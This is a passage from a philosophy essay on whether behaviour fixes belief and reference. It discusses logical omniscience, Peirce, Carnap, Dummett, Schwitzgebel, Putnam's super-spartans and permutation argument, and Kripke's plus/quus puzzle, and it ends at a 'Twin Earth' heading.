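Speaks objects that the problem arises again once people understand the sentence. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two others raised to the same power. Someone may know that the sentence means this without knowing whether it is true. But the theorem is necessary, so a sentence that means this must be true. If belief extends to everything that follows necessarily, anyone who believes that the sentence has this meaning also believes that it is true. In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach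 to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal defends the reply for mathematics but accepts that it ascribes too much knowledge unless it is combined with a computational model of belief.

Some ignorance doesn't seem to be about words. Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a two-digit number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. He thinks she already knew each step, including what the words meant. Other examples don't involve words. Suppose a man spends the afternoon trying to arrange 23 square tiles into a rectangle at least two tiles wide, while his neighbour can see that it won't work and doesn't try. They could differ in this way even if neither had heard a sentence about prime numbers.

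Another reply is that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments. P may be true throughout one compartment and "if P then Q" throughout another, but only their overlap guarantees Q. According to *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, Stalnaker thinks that deductive reasoning brings together separate dispositions to act. The chess player may have known about every relevant move without combining what he knew. But a necessary truth is true throughout every compartment, so this reply also needs the one about sentences. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that even the two replies together fail on their own terms. Schwarz adds that a player can often put together two or three facts but not seven or eight, which compartments don't explain. He thinks the player's problem is "one of access, not ignorance", because the player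 cannot retrieve what he knows in the form he needs.

One can also add impossible worlds, in which truths of logic or mathematics fail. Bjerring describes this as a familiar way to model agents who are not omniscient. For the ticket, B might contain ten worlds, one for each digit the twelfth decimal might be, and nine of them are impossible. The ticket is worth £6 on average until a calculation excludes those nine, and £10 afterwards. This predicts the right behaviour, but the proof that necessary truths are inert no longer works, because a necessary truth is no longer true in every world in the model. It is also unclear which impossible worlds people take seriously. Schwarz asks what situation the chess player had in mind when he thought his move was safe, given that he knew his opponent's bishop could move to the fatal square and how he would then have to respond.

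The remaining reply makes contents finer than sets of worlds. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* includes what a statement is about in its content. "23 is prime" and "water is H₂O" are true in the same worlds but are about different things, so someone might believe one without the other. The argument from modal knowledge needs this distinction. Two agents could have the same B, and therefore make the same choices, but differ over a necessary truth because only one of them has a belief about its subject.

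The ticket is a problem here too. If choices depend only on B and on values, a person who has never thought about the twelfth decimal should buy the ticket just as readily as one who has calculated it. If she refuses because she has no belief about the digit, then having that belief does affect choice. The argument depends on fine differences in belief that never affect choice, but in the best examples of fine differences, such as the ticket and the chess move, choices change.

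### What planners act on

People often act on beliefs about what is possible. A walker crosses a footbridge because she thinks it can hold her weight. Giannini and Schoonen (2022), in *Relational Troubles Structuralist Worries for an Epistemology of Powers-Based Modality*, mention similar beliefs, such as the belief that a teapot can break or that one could climb a certain tree. These look like modal beliefs that make an obvious difference to action.

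But these truths are contingent. The bridge's planks are sound in some worlds and rotten in others. "This bridge can bear me" is true only in worlds where they are sound, so learning it excludes worlds and changes choices, just as learning about rain does. S5 doesn't make it necessary, because "can" here means possible given the bridge's strength, which varies from world to world. Metaphysical possibility doesn't depend on the bridge's actual condition, since even a rotten bridge could have been sound and borne the walker's weight. By S5, this possibility exists whichever world is actual, so it gives the walker no good reason to step onto the bridge.

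"Could" can also describe what a person knows. An engineer who says she is building a flood wall because the river could burst its banks may mean only that nothing she knows rules out a flood. In the model, B contains some worlds with floods. The wall is worth building because it does well in those worlds, and she doesn't also need to believe that they are metaphysically possible.

Some philosophers think practical and metaphysical possibility are more closely related. On their view, something is possible if an actual thing has a power whose exercise would make it so. Seeing that a teapot can break would then be a first step towards knowing whether there could be disembodied minds. Giannini and Schoonen doubt that it is so easy, because if what a power is depends on its place in a network of all physical properties, perceiving that a tree is climbable would seem to require knowledge of the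 whole network. And even if the view explains how people could know remote possibilities, it doesn't give them a use for that knowledge.

Divers (2018), in *W(h)ither Metaphysical Necessity?*, asks how we would be worse off if we never made judgements of metaphysical necessity. He presumes that concepts such as cause, law and disposition are useful, because people rely on them throughout science and ordinary life, but he sees no comparable evidence that the concept of metaphysical necessity is useful. A chemist needs to know that gold is the element with atomic number 79, but it is hard to see what she would gain from knowing that this is necessary. Divers's question supports the idea that knowing what is metaphysically necessary rarely helps anyone, but not the stronger claim that it never affects behaviour. He grants that people familiar with the concept can sort examples correctly, treating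 "water is H₂O" as necessary and "water covers most of the Earth" as contingent, and their answers are behaviour even if nothing else depends on them.

### Reasoning with necessary truths

Beliefs about necessity also affect how people reason from suppositions. Suppose Iris and Jon both believe that water is H₂O, but only Iris thinks it has to be. Someone asks them to suppose that the rivers had held a clear, drinkable liquid with a different composition. Iris says the rivers would not have held water, while Jon says the liquid might have been water. Iris keeps "water is H₂O" as a premise when she considers how things might have gone, and Jon is willing to drop it.

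Divers and Elstein (2012) turn this into a general test in *Manifesting belief in absolute necessity*. Roughly, a rational person believes that P is absolutely necessary if and only if she is prepared to use P as a premise under every supposition about how things would have been. They exclude suppositions about how things actually are, because even Iris can suppose that chemists were wrong and water is an element, and conclude that Lake Geneva is mostly filled with an element. An older example also shows the difference between these two kinds of supposition. If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but it doesn't follow that if Oswald hadn't killed him, someone else would have.

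On this test, Iris and Jon have different behavioural profiles, since they would reason differently aloud. Divers and Elstein do not say whether the belief consists in a readiness to reason in this way or only causes it. The present argument works on either view, because two rational people who disagree about whether something is necessary will reason differently under some supposition.

Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, explains how necessary truths can matter to an agent even though they exclude no possible worlds. He accepts that everyone behaves as if necessary truths were true, and that in this thin sense everyone believes them. He also accepts that a person who claims to believe a necessary falsehood can at most believe that the words express a truth. But he distinguishes two richer ways of believing. Someone believes P judgementally if she is also disposed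 to assent, with understanding, to a sentence that means P. She believes P practically if she is disposed to reason in the way that P would justify, whether or not she can put P into words.

Pettit's main example is modus ponens, the principle that P and "if P then Q" together entail Q. Suppose a traveller knows that the ferry is cancelled and that if it is cancelled, a bus is running. She treats these facts as reasons to conclude that a bus is running. Most people reason this way without having studied logic, and when someone states the principle, they recognise it as something they always accepted. A necessary truth can therefore be informative without excluding any world, because people learn to state, examine and assent to a principle that their reasoning already followed. Pettit thinks that philosophy often works like this. People who have no concept of normality still discount how a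 tomato looks in strange lighting or to a colour-blind observer. In practice, they believe that the red things are exactly those that look red when the viewer and the lighting are normal, though they could not say so.

Assenting to more sentences cannot replace practical belief. Pettit cites Lewis Carroll's story in which the Tortoise accepts premises A and B, which together entail Z, but won't accept Z. The Tortoise demands a third premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be. Once he has C, he demands another premise linking A, B and C to Z, and so on without end. However many premises he accepts, he will never reach Z unless he is disposed to draw a conclusion from them.

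Pettit insists that practical belief is more than acting and judging as if P were true, because everyone does that anyway when P is a necessary truth. It doesn't follow that practical belief in a necessary truth could vary without any change in behaviour, because "acting as if P were true" describes how well a person's behaviour suits worlds in which P is true, not everything she would do. The traveller who reasons by modus ponens walks to the bus stop, while another traveller, who has the same two pieces of information but can't combine them, stays on the quay. They act differently even though modus ponens is valid in every world that either of them takes seriously. The same mistake appears in the formal argument, which goes from the fact that a necessary truth excludes no worlds to the conclusion that believing it changes nothing an agent does.

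## The reply that a belief with no effect on behaviour is no distinct belief

A person could seemingly hold beliefs about tropes and necessity that have no effect on what she does. Some philosophers think no such belief could exist, because having a belief consists at least partly in what one would do. Charles Peirce based his argument for this on the purpose of thinking. Rudolf Carnap reached a related conclusion by considering what makes a statement meaningful, and Michael Dummett did so by considering how speakers understand one another.

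### Peirce's maxim

David Hume thought belief was a special vividness in an idea, and so something that happens in consciousness. Engel (2005) explains in *Belief as a Disposition to Act* that the psychologist Alexander Bain instead tied belief to the will. Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, took from Bain the definition of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act".

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce argued that the only function of thought is to replace doubt with belief. He counted even a passenger's hesitation over whether to pay a fare with a nickel or five coppers as doubt. To acquire a belief, he held, is to acquire a habit, or rule of action, so beliefs differ only if they lead to different ways of acting. A difference in how they feel doesn't make them distinct if they settle the same doubt by producing the same rule, just as playing a tune in another key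 doesn't make it a different tune.

Peirce identifies a habit by what it would lead someone to do in any possible circumstances, however improbable, so he seems to compare whole behavioural profiles, not just actual behaviour. But his example of hardness doesn't fit well with this. He imagines a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He says that calling it soft would not be false, only an awkward way of arranging the facts, because what would have happened to it is not a question of fact. By the same reasoning, if nothing in a woman's life ever tested one of her beliefs, there would be no fact about whether she held it. In writings of 1902 that Engel quotes, Peirce instead treats every habit as a general law that no collection of actual cases exhausts. The argument against inert attitudes depends on this later view, since otherwise it would also rule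 out ordinary beliefs that people happen never to act on.

Peirce applies his principle to the dispute over communion. As he describes it, Catholics hold that the consecrated bread and wine are literally flesh and blood, although they look and taste the same as before, while Protestants generally hold that they are flesh and blood only figuratively. He argues that any belief about wine is either a belief that a particular thing is wine or a belief that wine has certain properties. Both kinds guide how the believer acts towards things she takes to be wine. Each such action responds to a perception and aims to produce a perceptible result. The action therefore concerns only what affects the senses, and the same is true of the habit of acting that way, the belief, and the idea of wine that the belief contains. He concludes that it is "senseless jargon" to say that something has every perceptible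 feature of wine but is really blood. On his view, Catholics and Protestants who agree about all the perceptible effects of the sacrament, in this life and the next, only imagine that they disagree about what it is.

According to Peirce's pragmatic maxim, our whole idea of a thing is our idea of the effects we take it to have, counting only effects that could conceivably matter in practice.

But many Catholics kneel before the consecrated bread, and most Protestants don't. If beliefs differ whenever they lead to different ways of acting, these people have different beliefs. Peirce reaches the opposite conclusion because he moves from what people do because of a belief to what effects they expect from the thing it is about. These are equivalent only if everyone acts solely to produce perceptible results. A Catholic who kneels because she thinks Christ is present need not be trying to produce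 anything she could see or taste. The widower who buys a second ring for the sake of its bare particular also cares about something other than perceptible effects.

Peirce also goes further than the claim that behaviour settles attitudes, since on his view people who differ only in what they say may still believe the same thing. He prints two diagrams that he thinks show the same arrangement of objects. He says a man might assert that some objects are arranged as in one diagram and deny that they are arranged as in the other, and he counts this as a difference in expression, not in belief. Similarly, Ada and Ben, who disagree about whether an apple's redness is a trope, would not have different beliefs merely because they answered a philosopher's questions differently.

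Engel argues that by the "effects" of a belief, Peirce's maxim means other conceptions and beliefs, not outward behaviour. On this reading, a belief is identified by the inferences that lead to it and from it. Engel also quotes Peirce's remark that beliefs, unlike other habits, are active in the imagination. Someone who believes that fire is dangerous, and imagines one breaking out beside him, also imagines jumping back, whereas someone who always puts his left leg into his trousers first probably doesn't picture this when he imagines getting dressed. If Engel is right, two people could act alike in every situation but have different beliefs, because they reasoned or imagined differently.

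### Carnap's geographers

Carnap's argument in *The Meaning Criterion* is about statements rather than habits. He holds that a statement is meaningful only if it has "factual content", meaning that one can at least conceive of experiences that would support it or its denial. "In the next room is a three-legged table" passes, because anyone can go and look. "There is a certain red whose sight causes terror" also passes. Nobody knows how to find this shade, but one can describe what it would be like to see it and feel terror. "Jupiter sits in this cloud" fails if the speaker adds that no perception could reveal Jupiter. Carnap thinks it is then as meaningless as "Berlin horse blue" and seems better only because it is grammatical.

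Carnap imagines two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who travel to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists or is only a legend. They will agree on whether it exists and on its position, shape and height. They disagree only when they speak as philosophers. The realist says that the mountain, besides having these properties, is real. The idealist says that only their perceptions of it are real. Neither proposes an experiment that could decide the matter. Carnap concludes that both theses are meaningless, and therefore neither true nor false. If he is right, neither geographer has a belief that the other lacks, because a meaningless thesis gives them nothing to believe.

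Carnap also offers an explanation of why the disagreement seems genuine. A person who says "that bench is small" may picture the bench as green and may also think of a musical note. She could add that the bench is green, but the note can't correspond to any fact about the bench. He suggests that realism may similarly express a feeling, such as that the mountain resists one's will.

Carnap's geographers say different things, and he grants that a philosophical viewpoint may have some practical influence on a scientist's work. So they aren't an example of two agents who act alike in every situation and therefore share their beliefs. His argument would instead count against inert beliefs by showing that some supposed objects of belief have no content. This depends entirely on his criterion for content, which a believer in tropes has good reason to reject. Her answers about the bowl of apples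 are some evidence that she understands her theory, even if no experience would support it.

Carnap treats other minds in the same way. He argues that "A is joyful" has the same theoretical content as a statement about A's expressions, words and gestures, or about how A would react under certain conditions. Someone who says "joyful" also expresses that she is imagining a feeling of joy, but she knows this feeling only from her own case and states no further fact about A. Saying that A is joyful but would never show it would then be like saying that Jupiter is in the cloud.

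However, A can have an experience that supports "A is joyful" simply by feeling joyful. The criterion requires only that a supporting experience be conceivable, without specifying whose. If A's own experience counts, a hidden feeling has factual content. If only observers' experiences count, using the criterion already assumes that a mental state must be observable to others, so it can't be used to prove this.

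### Dummett's manifestation requirement

Dummett starts from the premise that people use language to communicate. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), he says that nothing in a statement's meaning can lie "solely in the mind of the individual who apprehends that meaning". Two people who agree completely about how to use a statement therefore agree about its meaning. He compares meaning to the powers of a chess piece, which consist solely in its role under the rules, so a player can't add to them by thinking of the piece in a special way.

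Gersel (2024), in *McDowell's Overlooked Argument for Disjunctivism*, identifies two reasons behind this requirement. Dummett thought that if meaning could stay hidden, communication would rest on unsupported guesses about other minds. He also wanted to treat understanding as genuine knowledge, which people show by using words rationally, rather than as a mere habit of making noises. His argument can be set out as follows:

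1. Understanding a sentence is a form of knowledge that speakers of a language share.
2. If part of this knowledge could not show itself in use, speakers could only guess whether others had it.
3. Speakers who communicate successfully know what others mean and do not merely guess.
4. Therefore understanding must be able to show itself fully in use.
5. Therefore two speakers who would use a sentence in exactly the same way understand it in the same way.

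The second premise is open to doubt. People often have good evidence for things they can't observe, and a speaker might reasonably think that others understand a word as she does because they have similar brains and learned it in similar ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is close to a platitude that use determines meaning in some sense, but that the claim that communication reveals everything about meaning is not. It cites evidence from developmental psychology that some meaning exists before children have language.

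Even if the argument works, it is about understanding, and someone can understand "redness is a trope" without believing it. To reach a conclusion about belief, one has to add that if two people understand a sentence in the same way, and would assert it and argue from it in the same situations, they either both believe it or both disbelieve it. Someone who thinks a lifelong liar could keep up his pretence in every situation will deny this. The philosopher W. V. Quine kept the two subjects apart, writing that one may or may not be a behaviourist in psychology, but has no choice in linguistics.

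Dummett used his requirement to challenge realism about truth. Realists think that the statement "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he drank the hemlock" is either true or false, even though nobody will ever find out which. Dummett asked what speakers could do to show that they grasp a kind of truth that nobody can detect. Realists can answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that people show this grasp when they say that Socrates either sneezed or didn't, and that scientists show it when they rely on classical logic. Anti-realists reply that this shows only how widely people misunderstand truth. *What is the manifestation argument?* (2002) separates a strong version of the challenge from a weak one and argues that realists can meet both.

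John McDowell accepts part of the requirement. According to Gersel, he agrees that every difference in meaning must make a difference to people's rational use of language. But Dummett also wanted a theory of meaning that would let a complete outsider learn a community's way of thinking, and McDowell thinks no theory can do this. In his view, an outsider who hears the community speak will find regular patterns of sound but no meaning. People who know the language hear directly what others are saying, without working it out from the sounds.

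McDowell's reply matters for how one describes a behavioural profile. The profile might record that a woman would say that a storm is coming, or only that she would make certain sounds. A profile that records what she says already includes the content of her words, so two agents who share it unsurprisingly mean the same thing. McDowell denies that an outsider could find the meaning in a profile that records only sounds and movements. It doesn't follow that two agents could make all the same sounds and movements but mean different things. After all, the position of every speck of paint settles whether a portrait looks like its subject, even though nobody could tell this from a list of positions.

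### Dispositions to think and feel

Eric Schwitzgebel, who counts dispositions to think and feel as part of belief, names Peirce among his predecessors. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), he describes Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals. Daniel votes accordingly, makes it his policy to tip generously and feels certain that he is right. But he sounds condescending when he tells a man clearing tables that the job is as valuable as writing philosophy, and he listens more respectfully to well-dressed people. If he saw a labourer in a roomy aeroplane seat and an engineer squeezed into a middle one, he might briefly think something was wrong.

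Schwitzgebel gives so much detail to show how many dispositions to act, feel and think are relevant to what Daniel believes. He rejects the view that sincere endorsement is enough for belief, because a person who fully believes something must also live accordingly. He thinks Daniel is in an in-between state, neither fully believing nor simply lacking the belief, much as someone may be brave in some ways and cowardly in others.

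On this account, some beliefs can be distinct even if they never affect behaviour. Even if nothing would ever make the lifelong liar who believes in universals stop talking like a believer in tropes, he may still silently tell himself that matching apples share one redness, draw conclusions from this that he never reveals, and be secretly surprised by an argument against it. On Schwitzgebel's account, these dispositions help make him a believer in universals, so he differs in belief from a sincere believer in tropes who behaves exactly as he does.

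But the difference isn't in the liar's behaviour, so a dispositionalist who accepts this account can no longer say that overt behaviour settles belief. The account also only partly supports the claim that the liar has the belief. Schwitzgebel requires full believers to act on what they endorse, and the liar never does, which suggests that he too is in between believing and not believing. The account gives no reason to count something as a distinct belief if it made no difference even to inner speech, feeling or inference.

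Schwitzgebel thinks in-between cases also create a dilemma for representationalists. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) illustrates the dilemma with his example of a commuter who learns by email that a bridge on his route is closed. The commuter complains to his wife, pictures the closed bridge and works out another route, but the next morning he sets off towards the bridge as usual. If believing something means having the right representation in a "belief box", the commuter either has it or doesn't. If he does, it is hard to explain why he drives towards the bridge, and if he doesn't, why he planned another route. Appealing to degrees of confidence doesn't help, because he isn't gambling on a small chance that the bridge is open. Schwitzgebel says the commuter fits part of the pattern of reactions typical of the belief, and there is nothing more to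 discover.

Moore and Botterill reply that a person can store a representation without being able to retrieve it on every occasion. The groggy commuter may have fallen back on habit because he failed to retrieve what he had read. Someone who needs a hint to remember an old friend's name has likewise stored it but has trouble retrieving it. Other examples may involve conflicting beliefs, as with a man who feels sure of a higher power in church but not in debates. Still others may involve separate processes, only some of which are accessible to consciousness. People with blindsight, for instance, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can steer round objects there. Moore and Botterill also point out that beliefs need not take the form of sentences, since people have beliefs about how coffee smells. They think these explanations are more informative than a description of mixed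 dispositions.

This answers the dilemma by showing how someone can have a belief and not act on it. It doesn't refute dispositionalism, because Schwitzgebel could accept all these mechanisms and still say that "belief" refers to the pattern they produce.

It also suggests a new candidate for an inert belief. Suppose two old classmates have forgotten a friend's name and no hint would bring it back, but one of them still has a trace of it in his brain. If storing the name is enough for belief, only he still believes that the friend was called Konstantin, although both would answer every question alike. Moore and Botterill don't say this. They say that a belief may influence behaviour only in some circumstances, which leaves open whether a state that couldn't influence it in any circumstances would be a belief. Many representationalists would say it isn't, because a trace that nothing can retrieve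 doesn't play the role of a belief. The trace is like the difference between states 1 and 3 of the modulo-4 counter, which an engineer could use but the device never does.

### The Spartans who never wince

Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1963) describes people who have trained themselves to suppress all involuntary signs of pain. These "super-spartans" will calmly say they are in agony, but they never wince or scream. Putnam then imagines "super-super-spartans", who also refuse to talk about pain and pretend not to know what it is. One of them may privately think the pain is unbearable and that screaming would disgrace his family.

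To make this a counterexample, compare him with a person who has never felt pain but would behave in exactly the same way. They have the same profile, but only he is in pain. Pain is not a propositional attitude, but he also believes that he is in pain and wants it to stop, and the other person has neither attitude.

The example assumes that his resolve would survive every input, including bribes, threats, trusted friends and arguments against his code of honour. If any input could make him confess, the two profiles differ. A behaviourist might say that he is at least disposed to scream if he has no reason to hide his pain. But this explains his pain by appeal to his reasons, which are also mental. It also describes what he would do if his desires were different, and his profile includes this only if some input could change his desires.

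The example also assumes that a feeling can remain the same even without any of its usual effects on behaviour. Putnam compares pain with a disease, which normally causes certain symptoms but can occur without them. Most people have briefly hidden a pain, which makes the assumption plausible. A behaviourist may object that being able to hide pain sometimes does not show that one could always hide it. Gilbert Ryle pointed out that forgers have nothing to copy in a country without coins, and one might similarly argue that people could not hide pain if nobody had ever shown it. But this argument rules out only a world in which nobody has ever shown pain, and the super-super-spartans may have had ancestors who showed theirs.

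Pain suits the example better than most attitudes because it has a characteristic feeling. Believing that water is H₂O doesn't obviously feel like anything, so it is less clear what would remain of the belief if someone lost every disposition to act on it. Schwitzgebel's account includes silent thoughts, so it allows for a hidden belief that one is in pain, but this again means giving up the claim about overt behaviour.

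### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson goes further in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who take a great interest in the local weather. They perceive it, form beliefs about it and hope for certain kinds of weather. But they can't act, and they aren't even disposed to. Unlike paralysed people, whose injuries stop them from doing what they otherwise would, they never had any body parts meant to produce movement.

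Suppose one Weather Watcher expects rain tomorrow and another expects sunshine. Like the two paralysed patients, both do nothing in response to any input, so a defender of the claim that behaviour settles attitudes must again restrict it to agents who can act. But the Weather Watchers still cast doubt on the reason for accepting the restricted claim, which is that beliefs consist in dispositions to act. If the Weather Watchers' beliefs don't, a dispositionalist has to explain why human beliefs do.

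The dispositionalist might appeal to what the Weather Watchers would do if they had limbs, but that would depend on how the limbs were connected. The expectation of rain could make an arm reach for an umbrella or wave it away, and nothing about a creature that never had arms determines which connection is right. Stalnaker's definition has a similar problem, because it identifies beliefs by which actions would serve the agent's desires, and a Weather Watcher has no actions to choose between.

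Strawson's example assumes that thought doesn't depend on an ability to act. Someone who agrees with Peirce that the purpose of thought is to guide action could say that the Weather Watchers have sensations but no beliefs. To answer this, Strawson needs some other account of what makes one state an expectation of rain and another an expectation of sunshine. He could appeal to how the creatures learn from past weather, and to the surprise or disappointment they feel when an expectation fails. This would be close to the part of Schwitzgebel's account that deals with thinking and feeling. The Weather Watchers could then have dispositions, but none that an observer could detect in their behaviour.

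### Does the principle pass its own test?

One can ask what difference it makes to believe the philosophical claim "No difference in practice, no difference in belief". The corresponding question about experience is a problem for Carnap's criterion that only statements with factual content are meaningful, because it is hard to conceive of an experience that would support or refute the criterion. Carnap does say that every empirical science follows it in practice, and experience could bear on that. But even if the sciences do follow it, that might not show that the claims of philosophers and theologians, who don't, are meaningless.

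Peirce's maxim does better by its own test. People who accept it may stop arguing about transubstantiation and start asking what a theory would lead them to expect, while people who reject it may carry on arguing. This difference in practice is mainly a difference in what they discuss, and Carnap's realist and idealist differ in this way too. If discussion counts as practice, the maxim passes its own test, but so do many of the doctrines it was supposed to dismiss. If discussion doesn't count, it is less clear that the maxim passes, since a grocer would sell the same fruit whether or not he accepted it.

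The claim that hidden mental states exist, however, can easily pass the test. Suppose a surgeon is about to operate on a super-super-spartan who is equally willing to have an anaesthetic or go without. If she thinks he will feel the knife, she will give him the anaesthetic. If she thinks that someone who would never show pain can't have any, she may not. Her belief about his hidden pain affects what she does, and she acts on it to produce a result that he can feel, although she can't observe it. So the maxim gives her no reason to treat the question of whether he feels pain as empty.

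Another option is to treat the principle as a proposal about how to use the word "belief". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carnap suggested replacing disputes about what is real with practical decisions about which language to use. Schwitzgebel openly chooses his account of belief partly for its practical benefits, such as encouraging people to examine how they live. He thinks this is legitimate only where the facts allow more than one way of classifying a case. Such a proposal can be useful without being true, but it can't show that two agents with the same behavioural profile are alike inside. It is only a recommendation not to count their inner differences as differences in belief. People who want to explain how minds work, or to relieve pain that nobody can see, may have good reasons to reject it.

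## Whether behaviour fixes what words and thoughts are about

The super-super-spartan has a mental state that never shows in behaviour. A person can also show an attitude while her behaviour leaves it unclear what the attitude is about. Two people might both say that the well is full, lower a bucket and drink, yet be thinking about different liquids.

It isn't obvious what determines what a word or thought is about. Putnam (1981), in *Reason, truth and history*, argues that a line in the sand doesn't represent Winston Churchill just because it happens to look like him. Likeness isn't necessary either, since the printed words "Winston Churchill" refer to him without resembling him. Perhaps the words refer to him because of what people do with them. One can test this idea by keeping an agent's behaviour the same while reinterpreting her words or changing her surroundings.

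### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) describes a linguist learning a language that no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The speaker would say "gavagai" on the same occasions if the word applied to any of these. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

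The linguist could touch the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. To understand the answer, he must already have translated the speaker's word for "same". If it means "is the same as", a speaker who says yes is talking about a rabbit. If it means "belongs to the same animal as", he may be talking about parts. The linguist could also test adjectives. If he finds a brown rabbit with one white foot, and the speaker denies that there is a white gavagai anywhere in sight, this counts against "rabbit part", because the foot is a white rabbit part. To keep that translation, the linguist must take the speaker's "white" to mean "part of a white animal" here, and something else when the speaker talks about snow. Quine thought that such adjustments could always rescue a rival translation. But he didn't write out a complete rival for any language, so the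 adjustments might eventually conflict.

Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate. He held that a translation only has to fit speakers' dispositions to verbal behaviour, and that rival translations can fit all of these. He thought the same was true of English. A critic might reply that there is a right translation and behaviour merely underdetermines it. Perhaps a speaker means rabbits, rather than parts of rabbits, because his brain keeps track of whole animals, which a linguist can't tell by listening.

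If Quine is right, the claim that behaviour settles attitudes is safe. If the critic is right, the claim may be false, but the example doesn't refute it, because it involves only one speaker, whose words are translated in two ways. To refute the claim, the example would need two speakers with the same behavioural profile, one thinking about rabbits and the other about rabbit parts.

### Shuffling three objects

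Putnam's permutation argument shows how words can change their reference without any sentence changing its truth value. In a language for talking about only the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, a shuffled interpretation reassigns each name to a different object and adjusts which objects each predicate applies to, to match.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
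| "the Sun" | the Sun | the Earth |
| "the Earth" | the Earth | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | the Sun |
| "is a star" | true of the Sun | true of the Earth |
| "orbits" | true of Earth and Sun, Moon and Earth (in that order) | true of Moon and Earth, Sun and Moon (in that order) |

"The Earth orbits the Sun" is true on both the ordinary and the shuffled interpretations. On the shuffled one, "the Earth" refers to the Moon and "the Sun" refers to the Earth, and "orbits" is true of that pair. "The Moon is a star" is false on both interpretations. On the shuffled one, "the Moon" refers to the Sun, but "is a star" is true only of the Earth.

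The method works for any number of objects. Let π be the shuffle, which never takes two objects to the same object and leaves none out. A name that referred to a now refers to π(a), and a predicate that was true of the pair (a, b) is now true of (π(a), π(b)) and of no other pairs. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. Sentences built from these with "not", "and" and "or" do too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Something orbits the Earth" stays true, although the Sun now makes it true instead of the Moon. In general, some object meets the shuffled condition exactly when some object met the original one.

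The shuffle can also be repeated in every possible world, with the predicates adjusted each time. Every sentence is then true in the same worlds as before, so even a complete list of the circumstances in which each sentence is true doesn't determine what its words refer to. On Stalnaker's view, though, the content of a belief is just the set of worlds in which it is true, so the shuffle changes the reference of the words without changing the belief they express. The argument is more of a problem for people who think that a belief's content includes the particular objects it is about.

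One objection is that the Sun, not the Earth, causes people to say "the Sun". Putnam replied that "causes" is just another word that a shuffle can reinterpret. David Lewis answered that reference depends on causation itself, not on what anyone says about it, so an interpretation must fit the actual causal facts. This seems right, and it rules out many shuffles. It does less to rule out Quine's alternatives, because a rabbit that causes someone to say "gavagai" does so through its visible parts.

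Putnam aimed his argument at metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of how people describe it. His proof shows only that the truth values of sentences underdetermine reference, meaning that many ways of assigning reference to words fit the same truth values. Reference is indeterminate only if nothing else selects one of those assignments.

### Plus and quus

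Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies a similar doubt to arithmetic. Kripke defines a function called quus. If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is x + y, and otherwise it is 5. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic tells her that she used to mean quus by "plus", so she should have said 5 to keep to her old meaning. All her earlier answers fit both functions.

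Her earlier answers don't settle which rule she was following. Her behavioural profile also includes the fact that she would have said 125 if someone had asked sooner, which excludes this version of quus. But the sceptic can replace 57 with a number so long that she would die before she finished reading it. She isn't disposed to give any answer for numbers that size, so her whole profile fits both addition and the new function.

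Mistakes cause another difficulty. Suppose that when she is tired she forgets to carry, and says that 27 + 15 is 32. She may be adding badly, or correctly following an odd rule that gives 32 in such cases. If her dispositions to answer determined the rule, she could never be wrong. Asking what she would say if she made no mistakes doesn't help, because a mistake is a departure from the rule she means, and the sceptic is asking which rule that is. A better reply is that she would correct herself if she counted out 27 pebbles and 15 more. Her corrections are also part of her profile, and they show that many of her answers are slips. But they don't help with errors nobody could talk her out of, or with numbers too long to read.

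Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function she meant, which is a claim of indeterminacy. His reason is that her feelings, mental images and memories fit both functions, just as her behaviour does. If he is right, looking inside her would not settle what her behaviour leaves open.

### Lewis's reply that some referents are more natural

Lewis held that when several interpretations fit what people do and say, the correct one assigns the more natural referents. The members of a natural group, such as electrons or pieces of gold, are alike in ways that matter to how the world works. Other groups are arbitrary, such as the one consisting of Lake Geneva, every second Tuesday and the number 9. On this view, "plus" refers to addition rather than quus because addition is more natural, while quus needs a special clause about 57. The view also favours the ordinary interpretation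 of "star" over one that shuffles referents across the whole universe, which would make the word true of a jumble of unrelated things.

Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this position "anti-nominalism" because it requires that classes be real and that they divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Anyone who thinks that people sort things only for their own purposes will reject it. Even those who accept the division must explain why most words, such as "debt" and "sandwich", don't refer to very natural things. Fit must sometimes outweigh naturalness, and it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. If naturalness counted for too much, "jade", which people use for two different minerals, would refer to only one of them. Some candidates may also be equally natural. Philosophers still disagree about whether a lasting rabbit or its momentary stages are more basic.

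If Lewis is right, his view removes much of the indeterminacy but doesn't give the critic of behaviour a counterexample. How natural a referent is depends on the world, not on the agent. Two agents with the same profile in the same surroundings would therefore have the same referents, because naturalness and fit would be the same for both. If two agents with the same profile have different referents, something else must differ, such as their surroundings.

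### Twin Earth

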